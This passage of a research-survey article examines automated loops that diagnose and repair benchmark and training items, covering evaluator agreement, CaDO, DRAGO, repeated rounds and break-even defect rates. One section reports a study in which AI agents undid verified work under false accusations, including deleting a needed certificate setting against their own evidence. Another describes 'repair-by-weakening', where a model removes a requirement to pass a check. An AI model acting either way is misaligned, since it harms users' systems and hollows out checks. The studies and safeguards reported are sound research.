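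A commercial evaluator, built on a different model from any of the generators, then scores the result. In the final run it passed 97.8% of 9,074 items. To check the evaluator's reliability, Chen and colleagues had three models from other companies judge a sample without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement with the evaluator was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.13 at the production run's low failure rate (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The three models didn't agree much better with each other. The pass rate therefore measures how often one evaluator approved the items, and it may be well above the share that are sound.

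The disagreement was greatest on fill-in-the-blank items. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 both rejected 9.9% of those the evaluator had passed, compared with 1.0% of multiple-choice items. The most common reason for rejection was that the answer key left out acceptable answers. The hostile reviewer should have helped most here, since one of its five attacks looks for this fault. Chen and colleagues don't give results for the pipeline without the reviewer, so it isn't clear how many such faults it had already removed.

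There is little direct evidence that a model reviews its own work better in a new conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them in either the original conversation or a new one. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were planted. Reviews in a new conversation scored 28.6% and those in the original scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original conversation scored only 21.7%, mainly because it found fewer of the planted errors. In all the reviews, most of the reported errors matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real errors, so the scores probably understate the reviews' accuracy.

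*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same material and found that two fresh reviews by the model that had written it caught 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two different ones.

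A hostile prompt can also make a diagnoser reject sound work. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to assess research proposals. With an aggressive, fault-finding prompt, they rejected 63.8% of the sound ones on average. The rate was still 61.3% on a stricter set of highly rated proposals, which makes it less likely that the models were finding real flaws that human experts had overlooked. The named attacks that Chen and colleagues use are more specific than a general instruction to find faults, and may cause fewer false alarms. A builder could check this by running them on items known to be sound.

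### Fixed rules and calculations

Some checks need no judgment. A program can confirm that the answer key is among the options, that no option appears twice and that the reply format is valid. Such rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they become unreliable when they test wording as a stand-in for meaning.

Chen and colleagues used keywords in the evaluator's feedback to sort failed items by type of fault. The keyword rule attributed the failure to the distractors in 90.7% of the failed multiple-choice items, whereas a separate model given the same feedback did so in 22.0%. Feedback on a multiple-choice question almost always mentions the distractors, whatever is wrong with the question. The pipeline stores these labels with the corrections that guide later drafts, so a wrong diagnosis can also misdirect new items.

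If an item's content allows it, a program can calculate whether the item is right. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) applies numerical checks to formal specifications, which here are mathematical statements translated into a language that a computer can verify. In one dataset, the checks flagged 41 statements labelled "correct", and experts found real defects in all of them. In another, 8 of 12 flagged statements were defective. The four false alarms came from mistakes in connecting the checker to that project's data structures, not from the mathematics, so the reliability of these checks also depends on how items are converted into a form the program can calculate.

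### How CaDO diagnoses a causal question

CaDO, which Yu and Luo published in November 2026, puts most of its safeguards around that translation step. It repairs training sets of questions about cause and effect, not benchmarks. In one example from CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions written by a program, scurvy affects 82% of patients who eat no citrus and 37% of those who do, and the question is whether citrus lowers the chance of scurvy. The difference is 0.37 − 0.82 = −0.45, so the answer is yes. In the faulty version, the label is wrong and the rationale supports it by dropping the minus sign, so a model that reads the rationale may accept the mistake.

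CaDO's Formalizer, a small language model, receives only the text of the question. It translates the text three times into a formal query, which lists the variables, the causal links between them, the stated probabilities and what the question asks. A program then checks that the query's variable names appear in the text, that its numbers are exactly those in the text, and that the question mentions the right cause and effect.

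The query goes to a causal engine, a program that applies the rules of causal inference. If several formulas can answer the question, the engine calculates all of them. It marks the answer as exact only if the results agree to within 0.02 and rounding in the stated numbers couldn't reverse the answer. It also detects questions that leave out necessary information or that no formula can answer.

CaDO changes a label only when the engine's result is exact, all three readings agree and match the text, and the calculation does not depend on a formula that the dataset uses in place of the standard one. Yu and Luo call this firm ground. These conditions lead to six verdicts.

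| Verdict | When CaDO gives it | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The engine agrees with the label, and the rationale is sound | None |
| Rationale error | The engine agrees with the label, but the rationale is faulty | Replace the rationale |
| Label error | The engine disagrees on firm ground, and the rationale follows the text | Replace the label and rationale |
| Premise mismatch | The engine disagrees on firm ground, and the rationale uses numbers or links that the text doesn't contain | Replace the label and rationale |
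| Unanswerable | The reading is reliable, but the text determines no answer | Remove the question |
| Unresolved | There is no usable reading, the formulas conflict, or the engine disagrees without firm ground | None |

The last verdict is an abstention. CaDO doesn't guess at a correction, and a later step leaves the question out of the training set.

Two language models act as critics and check the interpretation behind every proposed change or removal. One compares the formal query with the original text. The other writes its own query, which the engine solves to see whether the answer is the same. Either critic can veto a repair, so a critic's mistake can block a good repair or let a bad one through, but neither critic can add an answer of its own to the dataset.

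### What CaDO caught, spoiled and left alone

To test the system, Yu and Luo planted defects in 1,080 of 3,599 CLadder questions. They flipped labels, changed numbers, removed or reversed causal links, reversed the direction of questions, and inserted wrong solutions written by a weaker model. They compared CaDO with a judge that saw the question, label and rationale and could keep, correct or drop each question. They also ran a solver that could not see the label, and dropped every question where its answer differed from the label. The judge, the solver and CaDO's critics all used GPT-6.1 Sol.

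| Method | Wrong labels corrected | Correct labels spoiled | Correct questions removed | Wrong labels among the original questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-blind solver | 0 | 0 | 164 | 8.9% |
| Model judge | 714 | 77 | 280 | 8.1% |
| CaDO | 508 | 6 | 154 | 7.6% |

The judge corrected more labels than CaDO, but it also changed 77 correct labels to wrong ones, compared with 6 for CaDO. In all 77 cases, the judge had answered the question wrongly itself. CaDO removed 344 of the defective questions and left 228 in the dataset with wrong labels. Yu and Luo consider this a good tradeoff for a training set, but someone building a benchmark would still have to find those 228.

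Most of the difference in spoiled labels seems to come from CaDO's caution, not from the engine alone. With a single reading, no critics and no requirement of high confidence, CaDO made 772 repairs, of which 63 were wrong, close to the judge's 77 out of 791. With the safeguards, it made 514 repairs, of which 6 were wrong. The safeguards therefore prevented 57 wrong repairs, but also about 200 correct ones.

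CaDO's flags had a precision of 95% and a sensitivity of 74%, and it flagged about 1% of the sound questions. The precision was high partly because 30% of the test questions were defective. If only 3% were, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 70%. Yu and Luo also ran CaDO on the original CLadder training set, which had a low defect rate. It changed the labels of only 6 of the 6,963 questions whose labels they had confirmed, so its repairs rarely introduced errors.

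CaDO's sensitivity varied with the type of defect. It flagged 86% of the reversed questions but only about half of those with a missing or reversed causal link, where its readings often disagreed. In Corr2Cause, another training set, rigid templates make the text easy to translate, and CaDO corrected all 1,166 defective questions without spoiling any. Both datasets offer favourable conditions because the answer to each question follows by fixed rules from what the text states. No engine can derive the answer to a question about history or case law this way.

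### Learning from a failed attempt

Other faults appear only when someone tries to do the task. In *WorkGenesis*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) check workplace assignments used to train AI agents by having an agent attempt them. Each assignment has a written request, reference files and a rubric with about 42 scoring criteria on average. The agent gets only the request, the files and its tools. A model then scores the result one criterion at a time.

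Whenever the agent doesn't get full marks on a criterion, the system has to decide whether the agent, the task or the rubric is to blame. Suppose the task is to write a sales report by region. If the agent adds up the figures wrongly, the agent is at fault and the assignment stays as it is. If the spreadsheet doesn't record regions, the task is at fault. If the rubric demands a chart that nobody asked for, the rubric is at fault. Marks lost on one criterion can have more than one cause. The system repairs faults in the task and the rubric, but never edits the real documents it based the assignment on.

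At first, the average assignment had 1.66 criteria with a fault in the rubric and 0.92 with a fault in the task. After three rounds of checks, both figures were necessarily zero, because the system accepts an assignment only when it finds no such faults, and discards one if the same criterion still fails the check after three rounds. The zeros therefore don't measure how many defects the diagnoser missed.

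If the diagnoser attributes a failure to the agent when the criterion was unreasonable, the defect stays in the rubric. If it attributes the failure to the rubric when the criterion was fair but difficult, the repair may make the assignment easier than it should be. The diagnoser also looks only at criteria on which the agent lost marks, so it misses any wrong criterion that the agent happens to satisfy. This is a particular risk here because one model, GLM-5.2, writes the assignments, attempts them, scores the attempts and diagnoses the failures.

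Zhu and colleagues have evidence that the assignments are useful for training. Training a 35-billion-parameter model on 20,000 of GLM-5.2's attempts at them raised its pass rate on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional tasks, from 13.4% to 25.2%. But a model can learn from an assignment even if a few of its criteria are wrong. In a benchmark, those criteria would lower the scores of correct work.

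## How a correction creates new inconsistencies

A false alarm doesn't change an item until the corrector acts on it. Even a correct diagnosis can lead to damage, because the edit that removes one fault may introduce another. Whether a loop improves a benchmark depends on how many defects its edits remove and how many they add.

### Four harmful edits to one item

A builder can turn the earlier problem about Maya's shopping into a multiple-choice item by adding three distractors. A model will answer $4 if it counts two pens, $8 if it leaves out the pen, and $14 if it gives the amount Maya spends. The table shows the original item and four versions that a corrector might produce.

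| Version | Question | Options | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya buys three notebooks at $4 each and a pen at $2. How much change does she get from $20? | A $4, B $6, C $8, D $14 | B |
| Edit after a false alarm | Maya buys three notebooks at $4 and a pen at $2. How much change does she get from $20? | A $4, B $6, C $8, D $14 | B |
| Repair of a symptom | Maya buys three notebooks at $4 and a pen at $2. How much change does she get from $20? | A $4, B $6, C $8, D $16 | B |
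| Partial edit | Maya buys three notebooks at $4 each and a pen at $4. How much change does she get from $20? | A $4, B $6, C $8, D $14 | B |
| Edit that makes the item easier | Maya spends $14 in a shop. How much change does she get from $20? | A $4, B $6, C $8, D $14 | B |

The original item is sound. Suppose a diagnoser wrongly flags the question as wordy, and the corrector deletes "each". Now $4 could be the price of all three notebooks, in which case Maya would spend $6 and get $14 back. That is option D, so the item has two defensible answers. A corrector can also replace a correct answer key with a wrong one, as the model judge in Yu and Luo's test did with 77 labels.

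If a diagnoser then checks the damaged version, it may correctly report that option D is also defensible. The corrector replaces $14 with $16, which removes the second defensible answer but not the ambiguity in the price that caused it. A model that takes $4 as the price of all three notebooks will no longer find its answer among the options and will have to guess what the writer meant.

The partial edit starts from the original item again. The diagnoser finds that the shop's price list gives $4 for a pen, and the corrector updates the question but not the key or the rationale. The right answer is now $4, but the key still has the old answer, so the item penalises models that calculate correctly.

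In the last version, the corrector responded to a solver's wrong answer by stating the total in the question. The new question is clear and its answer key is correct, so it would pass any check for defects. But it tests only a subtraction, while the original also required a multiplication and an addition. The change would show up only in a comparison with what the item was meant to test.

Partial edits are easier to avoid when an item's parts are separate and named. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, studied a system that turns business questions into interactive charts. A model first writes a specification with separate fields for the goal of the analysis, its constraints and the data it covers. Repairs targeting specific types of error in these fields raised the share of correct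 specifications from 52.42% to 80.42%. When models wrote the chart's code directly, a misunderstood constraint could be spread through the program and hard to find. However, the researchers had human-written statements of what each question meant, and a loop that drafts new test items usually has no such reference to check its drafts against.

### When models rewrote real benchmark questions

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when models repair existing items. Their toolkit uses language models to judge multiple-choice questions against 19 writing rules from education research. Some rules concern serious faults, such as a second correct answer, and others concern form, such as numerical options out of order. The team took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and asked three models to correct each one, given a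 list of the rules it broke. The judges then checked the corrected questions against the rules again.

| Model | Two or more flaws before | Two or more flaws after | No flaws after | At least one new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

The rewrites left fewer questions with several flaws, but more than half of the questions gained a new flaw. Claude Sonnet produced the most questions without flaws and also the most with new flaws, perhaps because it changed more of the text.

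Some of the new flaws may be errors by the judges. The best single judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of verdicts about benchmark questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. If each question satisfied 15 rules before the rewrite and the judges wrongly marked just 3% of those rules as broken afterwards, 37% of the questions would appear to have a new flaw even if the rewrites had introduced none. The table counts minor and serious flaws alike, so it doesn't show how many questions became unusable.

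Balepur and colleagues also compared older benchmarks with their revised versions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU benchmark, with extra distractors written by language models. Ten models averaged 79% accuracy on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. But the share of questions with an accidentally correct distractor rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible distractors from 7% to 17%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and a model added the distractor "does not change", so a test taker who knows the answer can only guess which of the two the key lists.

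The model-written distractors may be no worse individually than the old ones. MMLU has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has up to ten, so there are more chances for a distractor to be correct by accident. If three distractors include a correct answer 10% of the time, nine of the same quality would do so about 27% of the time, assuming independence. Adding options is therefore roughly enough to explain the rise to 22%. Still, some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from these defects rather than from greater difficulty.

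GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of the HellaSwag benchmark, shows a different tradeoff. The share of questions with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of unequal length fell from 52% to 43%. However, the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. Balepur and colleagues suggest automated filtering may be the cause. GoldenSwag's builders selected questions instead of rewriting them, so no individual question got worse, but the questions they kept had this fault more often.

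### Correct work and false accusations

A corrector could prevent some of this damage by rejecting a bad diagnosis. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do this when someone wrongly blames their work. The researchers built 365 tasks in which an agent looks after files or online services. Every scored run started from a state they had verified as correct. A message or document then blamed the agent's work for a later problem, without prescribing a remedy.

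The agent could see records that supported the existing work, but the evidence needed to settle the matter was on systems it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work in place and ask for that evidence. To measure damage, the researchers replayed a fixed set of events, such as 60 secure connections to a website, and counted a run as damaging if any of them failed.

Across 14 models, the share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax M2.7. In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed an approved certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol found that no replacement certificate existed and that the website needed the setting for secure connections, but it deleted the setting anyway and the secure site went down. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

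Stronger models did less damage overall, but when they did damage the work, they had often already found the evidence against the accusation. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those runs it had first cited the records that supported the work. Asking a corrector to weigh the evidence before it edits may therefore not be enough to prevent damage.

How an accusation reached the agent also mattered. When it was part of the project's standing instructions or notes, agents accepted it and made a destructive change in 39.7% of runs. In a loop, the diagnosis also reaches the corrector as part of its assigned job. Agents were about 7 percentage points less likely to defend work they had just completed than earlier work with saved evidence, although the average damage was slightly lower for the new work. This could matter when the generator corrects its own fresh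 draft.

These rates probably overstate how often a corrector would spoil a sound test item. The agents had no way to check the accusation, whereas a corrector can redo Maya's arithmetic or reread the source. Many of the accusations also came with pressure, such as urgency or a manager's authority. However, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) cites earlier work in which just adding "Are you sure?" to a prompt made models less confident and led them to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

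Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3. Without them, the models damaged the work in 42% of runs. Telling the models to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13%. Blocking destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user reconfirmed the action reduced it to 12%. Blocking them only when the recent transcript showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence reduced it to 11%. All the accusations were false, so the experiment didn't measure how many justified corrections the safeguards would have prevented.

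### DRAGO's rule for accepting an edit

Another safeguard is to keep the old version unless the corrector's edit is measurably better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes DRAGO, a system that applies this principle to repairing formal specifications rather than benchmark items. A model translates a written problem into a formal specification, and a solver computes the answer from it. The solver reports an error if the specification doesn't run, but a specification that runs may still describe the wrong problem.

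The researchers compared DRAGO with self-review, in which a model looks for faults in its own specification, rewrites it and always keeps the rewrite. DRAGO replaces the model's critique with programmed checks that need no reference answer. Some checks confirm that the specification uses only declared names and types. Others run the solver again with parts of the specification removed, to find which part causes a contradiction. A third group compares the specification with the text, for example by counting the objects in each. Each finding includes the affected part, the evidence and a local repair.

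A model then proposes a rewrite, and DRAGO accepts it only under three conditions:

- The new version runs and keeps the required names and structure.
- The total weight of the serious faults that the checks find is strictly lower than before.
- The rewrite passes a set of conservative checks, which depend on the type of problem.

The conservative checks are meant to prevent what the researchers call "repair-by-weakening". In planning problems, for example, a rewrite can't reduce the number of goals, and it can only move the number of objects closer to a number stated in the text. Without these rules, a model could remove a fault by removing the requirement that exposed it, as the last edit to Maya's problem did when it removed the difficult steps.

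Self-review broke 1,006 of 8,559 initially correct specifications (11.8%), more than it repaired. DRAGO broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%). For logic problems, "correct" means only that the specification produced the right answer, so some specifications counted as correct may have described the problem wrongly.

Self-review was more useful in constraint programming, which covers tasks such as scheduling, and it raised accuracy for all four models on both benchmarks. Many of the first drafts didn't run at all, and the solver's error messages gave the model reliable information about what to repair. The researchers couldn't count the specifications that self-review broke there because they recorded only the final results of those runs.

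DRAGO's low rate of damage came mostly from its acceptance rule, which rejected 94.6% of the proposed rewrites that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Its diagnosis was imprecise. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 5,020 logic specifications, of which about 3,900 were correct. Self-review flagged all of the wrong ones and 90.6% of the correct ones. DRAGO's checks flagged 95.3% of the wrong ones and 42.6% of the correct ones, so about 60% of its flags were still false alarms.

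The researchers also tested the diagnostic checks and the acceptance rule separately. On ProverQA-hard, a set of logic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 77.1% without any repair. With DRAGO's diagnosis but no acceptance rule, it scored 77.0%, because the repairs broke about as many specifications as they fixed. With both, it scored 89.4%. Adding the acceptance rule to self-review improved accuracy by only 1.1 points on average across all the benchmarks, since a strict rule can protect sound specifications from a poor diagnosis but can't repair faulty ones.

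One scheduling problem shows how diagnosis can separate a symptom from its cause. The specification required bus drivers' shifts to cover jobs 1 to 24, but the data numbered them 0 to 23, with 0 as a placeholder. The solver reported that there was no solution and pointed to job 24. Self-review attributed the failure to the placeholder, but the problem still had no solution after the resulting repair. DRAGO found that removing the coverage requirement made the problem solvable, and it reported the range of job numbers in the data. The model then limited the requirement to jobs in that range. DRAGO used the deletion only to locate the fault, because leaving the requirement out would have made the problem much easier.

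The acceptance rule cannot catch errors that its checks miss. In another problem, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types, so he must belong to the sixth. The specification included the statement that every bird of each type is a wild turkey, but omitted the statement that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six types. It ran without errors and returned "uncertain". None of DRAGO's checks detected the missing statement, so the wrong answer remained.

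A benchmark builder could apply a similar rule to Maya's problem by having a program recalculate the answer from the edited question and reject the edit if the result doesn't match the key. This would catch the change to the pen's price, but it would miss the deleted "each" if the program also read $4 as the price of one notebook. It would also accept the easier question unless the rule required the same number of calculation steps.

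### Deriving the break-even point

The harm from bad edits can outweigh the benefit from good ones. In the previous section's example, the diagnoser caught 80 of the 100 defective items among 1,000 drafts and raised 90 false alarms. If the corrector fixes 75% of the defective items it receives and breaks 10% of the sound ones, it removes 60 defects and adds 9. That leaves 49 defective items (100 − 60 + 9), so the defect rate falls from 10% to 4.9%.

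Repairing the flagged items keeps all 1,000 but leaves a defect rate of 4.9%, about twice the 2.4% that dropping them would give. Most of the remaining defects are in the 170 edited items, which contain 29 (17%), while the 830 unedited items contain 20. A builder who records which items the corrector changed will know where human review is most useful.

With d, s and f again standing for the starting defect rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, let r be the share of correctly flagged items that the corrector fixes, and b the share of falsely flagged items that it breaks. As shares of all drafts, the loop removes s·r·d defects and adds f·b·(1 − d). These are equal when the starting defect rate is

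d* = f·b / (s·r + f·b)

In the example, s·r is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 and f·b is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so d* is 0.01 / 0.61, or about 1.6%. Below that defect rate, the loop adds more defects than it removes. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts were defective, it would fix 6 and break about 10 others, leaving about 14 defective. So although the loop halves the defects in rough drafts, it would add defects to a carefully written benchmark.

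The break-even rate rises quickly if the diagnoser or corrector makes more errors. If the corrector broke half of the falsely flagged items instead of 10%, the rate would be 7.7%. If the corrector still broke 10% but the diagnoser flagged 40% of sound items, close to DRAGO's rate on logic problems, the break-even rate would be 6.3%.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for any step in which a model revises an answer. If p is the share of answers that are right at the start, c the share of wrong answers that the step corrects and γ the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy improves only when

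c > γ·p / (1 − p)

For a repair loop, c is s·r, γ is f·b and p is 1 − d. If 75% of the answers are right initially, the loop improves the set only when its correction rate is more than 3 times the rate at which it spoils right answers. At 95%, the correction rate must be more than 19 times as high. A step that spoils more than 1 in 19 right answers therefore can't improve a set that is already 95% correct, even if it corrects every wrong answer.

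Before-and-after totals don't show how often a corrector fixes wrong answers or how often it spoils right ones. Reitich re-examined a published test in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school maths problems correctly, reviewed its own answers and ended with 183 correct. Those scores are consistent with GPT-4 spoiling anywhere from 8 right answers, if it corrected none of its 9 wrong ones, to 17, if it corrected all 9.

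The rates also depend on what the corrector receives. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral solve 500 arithmetic problems. Alone, Llama scored 83.8% and Mistral 34.6%. When Llama saw Mistral's worked solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its score fell to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 wrong answers, spoiled only 10 right ones and reached 85.2%. A loop in which a cheap, weak model critiques a stronger model's items may likewise spoil more items than it fixes. In a programming test, revision broke 28 of 357 working programs, but it broke 100 when the revision prompt included material from another model.

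The counts that Vaccarino and colleagues published are enough to calculate break-even rates for real repairs. The table uses their results for the model Gemma 4 31B on two sets of logic problems, with counts combined across several runs on the same problems.

| Problems | Method | Correct specifications broken | Wrong specifications fixed | Starting defect rate | Break-even defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
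| FOLIO | Self-review | 47 of 859 | 55 of 151 | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| FOLIO | DRAGO | 8 of 859 | 34 of 151 | 15.0% | 4.0% |
| ProverQA-hard | Self-review | 49 of 1,127 | 35 of 373 | 24.9% | 31.7% |
| ProverQA-hard | DRAGO | 2 of 1,127 | 130 of 373 | 24.9% | 0.5% |

Self-review helped slightly on FOLIO, where the starting defect rate was just above the dataset's break-even point, and hurt slightly on ProverQA-hard, where the rate was below that dataset's break-even point. The first drafts on ProverQA-hard had a higher defect rate, but self-review fixed a much smaller share of the defects. A loop that works on one kind of item may not work on another.

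Improving the generator may also raise the break-even rate. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder for them to correct. If that is right, a better generator produces fewer defects, but the corrector fixes a smaller share of them. In the example with 1,000 drafts, if the corrector fixed 30% of flagged defects instead of 75%, the break-even rate would rise from 1.6% to 4%.

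Revision often helps, even without outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer problems and then revise their own answers. For the five models combined, revision improved results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT problems, which are logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On these problems, revision removed about two thirds of the errors and spoiled at most 2.1% of any model's answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without spoiling any.

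The same model did less well on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Revision changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% of the answers had been right at the start, so revision spoiled more than a third of the correct ones. Stav and colleagues suggest that revision is safer on SAT because a model can easily check a solution. If the same holds for test items, repair is best suited to items whose answer key a program can recompute. Dropping a flagged item may be safer when the result is hard to check.

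## What repeated rounds and stopping rules do to quality

The break-even rates above apply to a single round of diagnosis and repair, but many loops allow more. ActuBench gives a failed item one retry, for example, and WorkGenesis allows three rounds. Each extra round lets more items pass, but it also gives defective items another chance to pass.

A loop that repairs each item until the diagnoser finds no fault selects for items that satisfy the diagnoser. These items are valid only to the extent that the diagnoser can tell valid items from defective ones. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way to do economic theory with AI agents, warns of the same problem with proofs. If a checker can't break a claim, that shows only that its attempts so far have failed, not that the claim is true.

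### A model of repeated rounds

Suppose a builder wants one item on each of 1,000 topics. The generator's drafts are valid 90% of the time on the 500 easy topics and 20% of the time on the 500 hard ones. The diagnoser passes 90% of valid drafts and 20% of defective ones. When the diagnoser rejects a draft, the generator writes a new one from scratch, and the diagnoser judges it independently of the earlier drafts.

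In the first round, the diagnoser passes 83% of the drafts on easy topics (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 34% of those on hard topics (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2). It accepts 585 items in total, of which 495 are valid. The generator then tries the remaining topics again.

| Round | Easy topics left | Hard topics left | Items accepted | Share of these that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 585 | 85% |
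| 2 | 85 | 330 | 183 | 70% |
| 3 | 14 | 218 | 86 | 59% |
| 4 | 2 | 144 | 51 | 55% |

The overall share of accepted items that are valid falls in later rounds because most easy topics pass early and leave the hard ones, not because the generator or the diagnoser gets worse. In every round, about 98% of the accepted items on easy topics are valid, compared with 53% on hard topics.

Limiting the number of rounds therefore raises average validity only by leaving out hard topics. An item on a hard topic is as likely to be defective if it passes in round one as in round three. To get more reliable items on those topics, the builder needs a better generator or diagnoser.

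A stricter diagnoser can be worthwhile here, because a false alarm only means generating another draft. Suppose the diagnoser passed 60% of valid drafts and 5% of defective ones, and the loop continued until every topic had an item. It would need about four drafts per topic instead of two, but 13% of the items would be defective instead of 25%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) gives similar advice for choosing among many sampled answers, where a verifier can miss some correct answers as long as the ones it accepts are reliable. A stricter diagnoser is riskier in a loop that edits failed items instead of replacing them.

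### What happens with real answers

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) studied repeated sampling, in which a model attempts the same problem many times. It reported that more attempts produced correct answers to more problems, but that common methods of picking out the correct answers didn't always keep up. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated an imperfect verifier and found that false acceptances lowered the share of problems eventually solved, because work on a problem stops once the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

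*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the reliability of accepted answers changes with the number of attempts. The researchers studied collecting maths training data by having a model sample solutions until an automatic verifier accepts one. They grouped problems by the number of attempts needed and had human experts mark a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight.

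Rao and colleagues also explain the increase mathematically. Let α be the share of a model's solutions to a problem that are correct, and ε the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts every correct solution, the chance that an accepted one is wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, but α is probably low after a long run of failures. The lower α is, the more likely an accepted solution is to be wrong. In their analysis, the chance of a wrong solution approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, because there may be problems the model almost never solves. In the example with 1,000 topics, it levels off at 47%, because a fifth of the drafts are valid even on hard topics. A real syllabus may include topics on which the generator almost always fails, so late rounds could be worse than the table suggests.

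Two language models that marked the accepted solutions found far fewer errors than the experts did. In the group that needed five to eight attempts, the models judged 12.6% and 24.4% of solutions wrong, while the experts judged 49% wrong. A builder who used a model to estimate the error rate of late rounds could therefore greatly underestimate it.

### When the diagnoser repeats a mistake

The example assumes that each retry is a new draft with an independent verdict. Suppose instead that the same defective item is resubmitted unchanged. If the diagnoser's mistakes are random, the item has a 20% chance of passing each check and a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. If the diagnoser always repeats its verdict on the same item, the chance stays at 20% however often it checks. But then a sound item that it wrongly rejects can pass only if the corrector changes it, which may make it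 worse.

The diagnoser can also make the same mistake on every draft about a topic. In the earlier example of Maya's shopping, a free pen makes her correct change $8, but a diagnoser that overlooks the offer gets $6. It will reject every draft with the correct key and accept the first one with $6. If 90% of drafts have the correct key and the rest have $6, the loop has a 10% chance of accepting a wrong item after one round and a 27% chance after three. Without a limit on rounds, it will eventually accept the wrong key.

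Repeated mistakes don't always make later rounds worse. Suppose the diagnoser passes every defective draft on a fifth of the topics and catches every one on the rest. As before, 85% of the items accepted in round one are valid. In round two, 98% are valid, because nearly all the topics on which the diagnoser misses defects already passed in round one. The same average error rates can therefore produce good or bad late rounds, and a builder has to inspect items from each round to find out which.

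### Wrong answers that pass after repair

*DATUM* (Wang, 2026) followed wrong answers through checking, repair and re-checking. The system checks reasoning about places, such as which gallery is nearest to an address. A language model translates the question and the reasoning into formal statements. A program then recalculates the distances, directions and times from the data supplied with the question and reports which step is wrong.

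The test used 585 questions that GPT-4o had answered, 158 of them wrongly according to the published keys. With GPT-6 Sol as the translating model, DATUM accepted 374 answers (4 of them wrong), rejected 133 and left 78 undecided. GPT-4o then revised the 133 rejected answers using DATUM's reports. DATUM accepted 100 of the revised versions, including 2 that were still wrong, and rejected the other 33.

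About 1% of the answers accepted at the first check were wrong, compared with 2% of those accepted after repair. With so few errors, the difference could be chance. One of the four errors counted at the first check was actually a mistake in the published key, which placed the pyramids of Giza south of Karnak when they are to the north.

Wang ran the same cycle with three judges that used GPT-6 Sol without the recalculation. The second column shows how many of 124 wrong answers GPT-4o corrected with each checker's feedback.

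| Checker | Wrong answers corrected | Wrong answers accepted at first check | Wrong answers accepted after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATUM | 103 | 4 | 2 |
| Judge with a list of error types | 84 | 33 | 24 |
| Judge that labels each step | 83 | 27 | 19 |
| Judge with a plain prompt | 72 | 55 | 22 |

Of the wrong answers accepted by the judge with a list of error types and the judge that labels each step, about 40% were accepted at the re-check. One likely reason is that GPT-4o revised each answer to meet the judge's criticism, and the same judge then decided whether the revision was right. DATUM recalculates the result, so a more persuasive explanation does little to help a wrong answer pass.

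DATUM left 13% of the answers undecided, often because it couldn't express the question formally. It also requires questions whose answers follow from the supplied data. The experiment measured repaired answers rather than benchmark items, but a loop that revises an answer key and sends it back to the same diagnoser runs the same risk.

### A check that supplies the content

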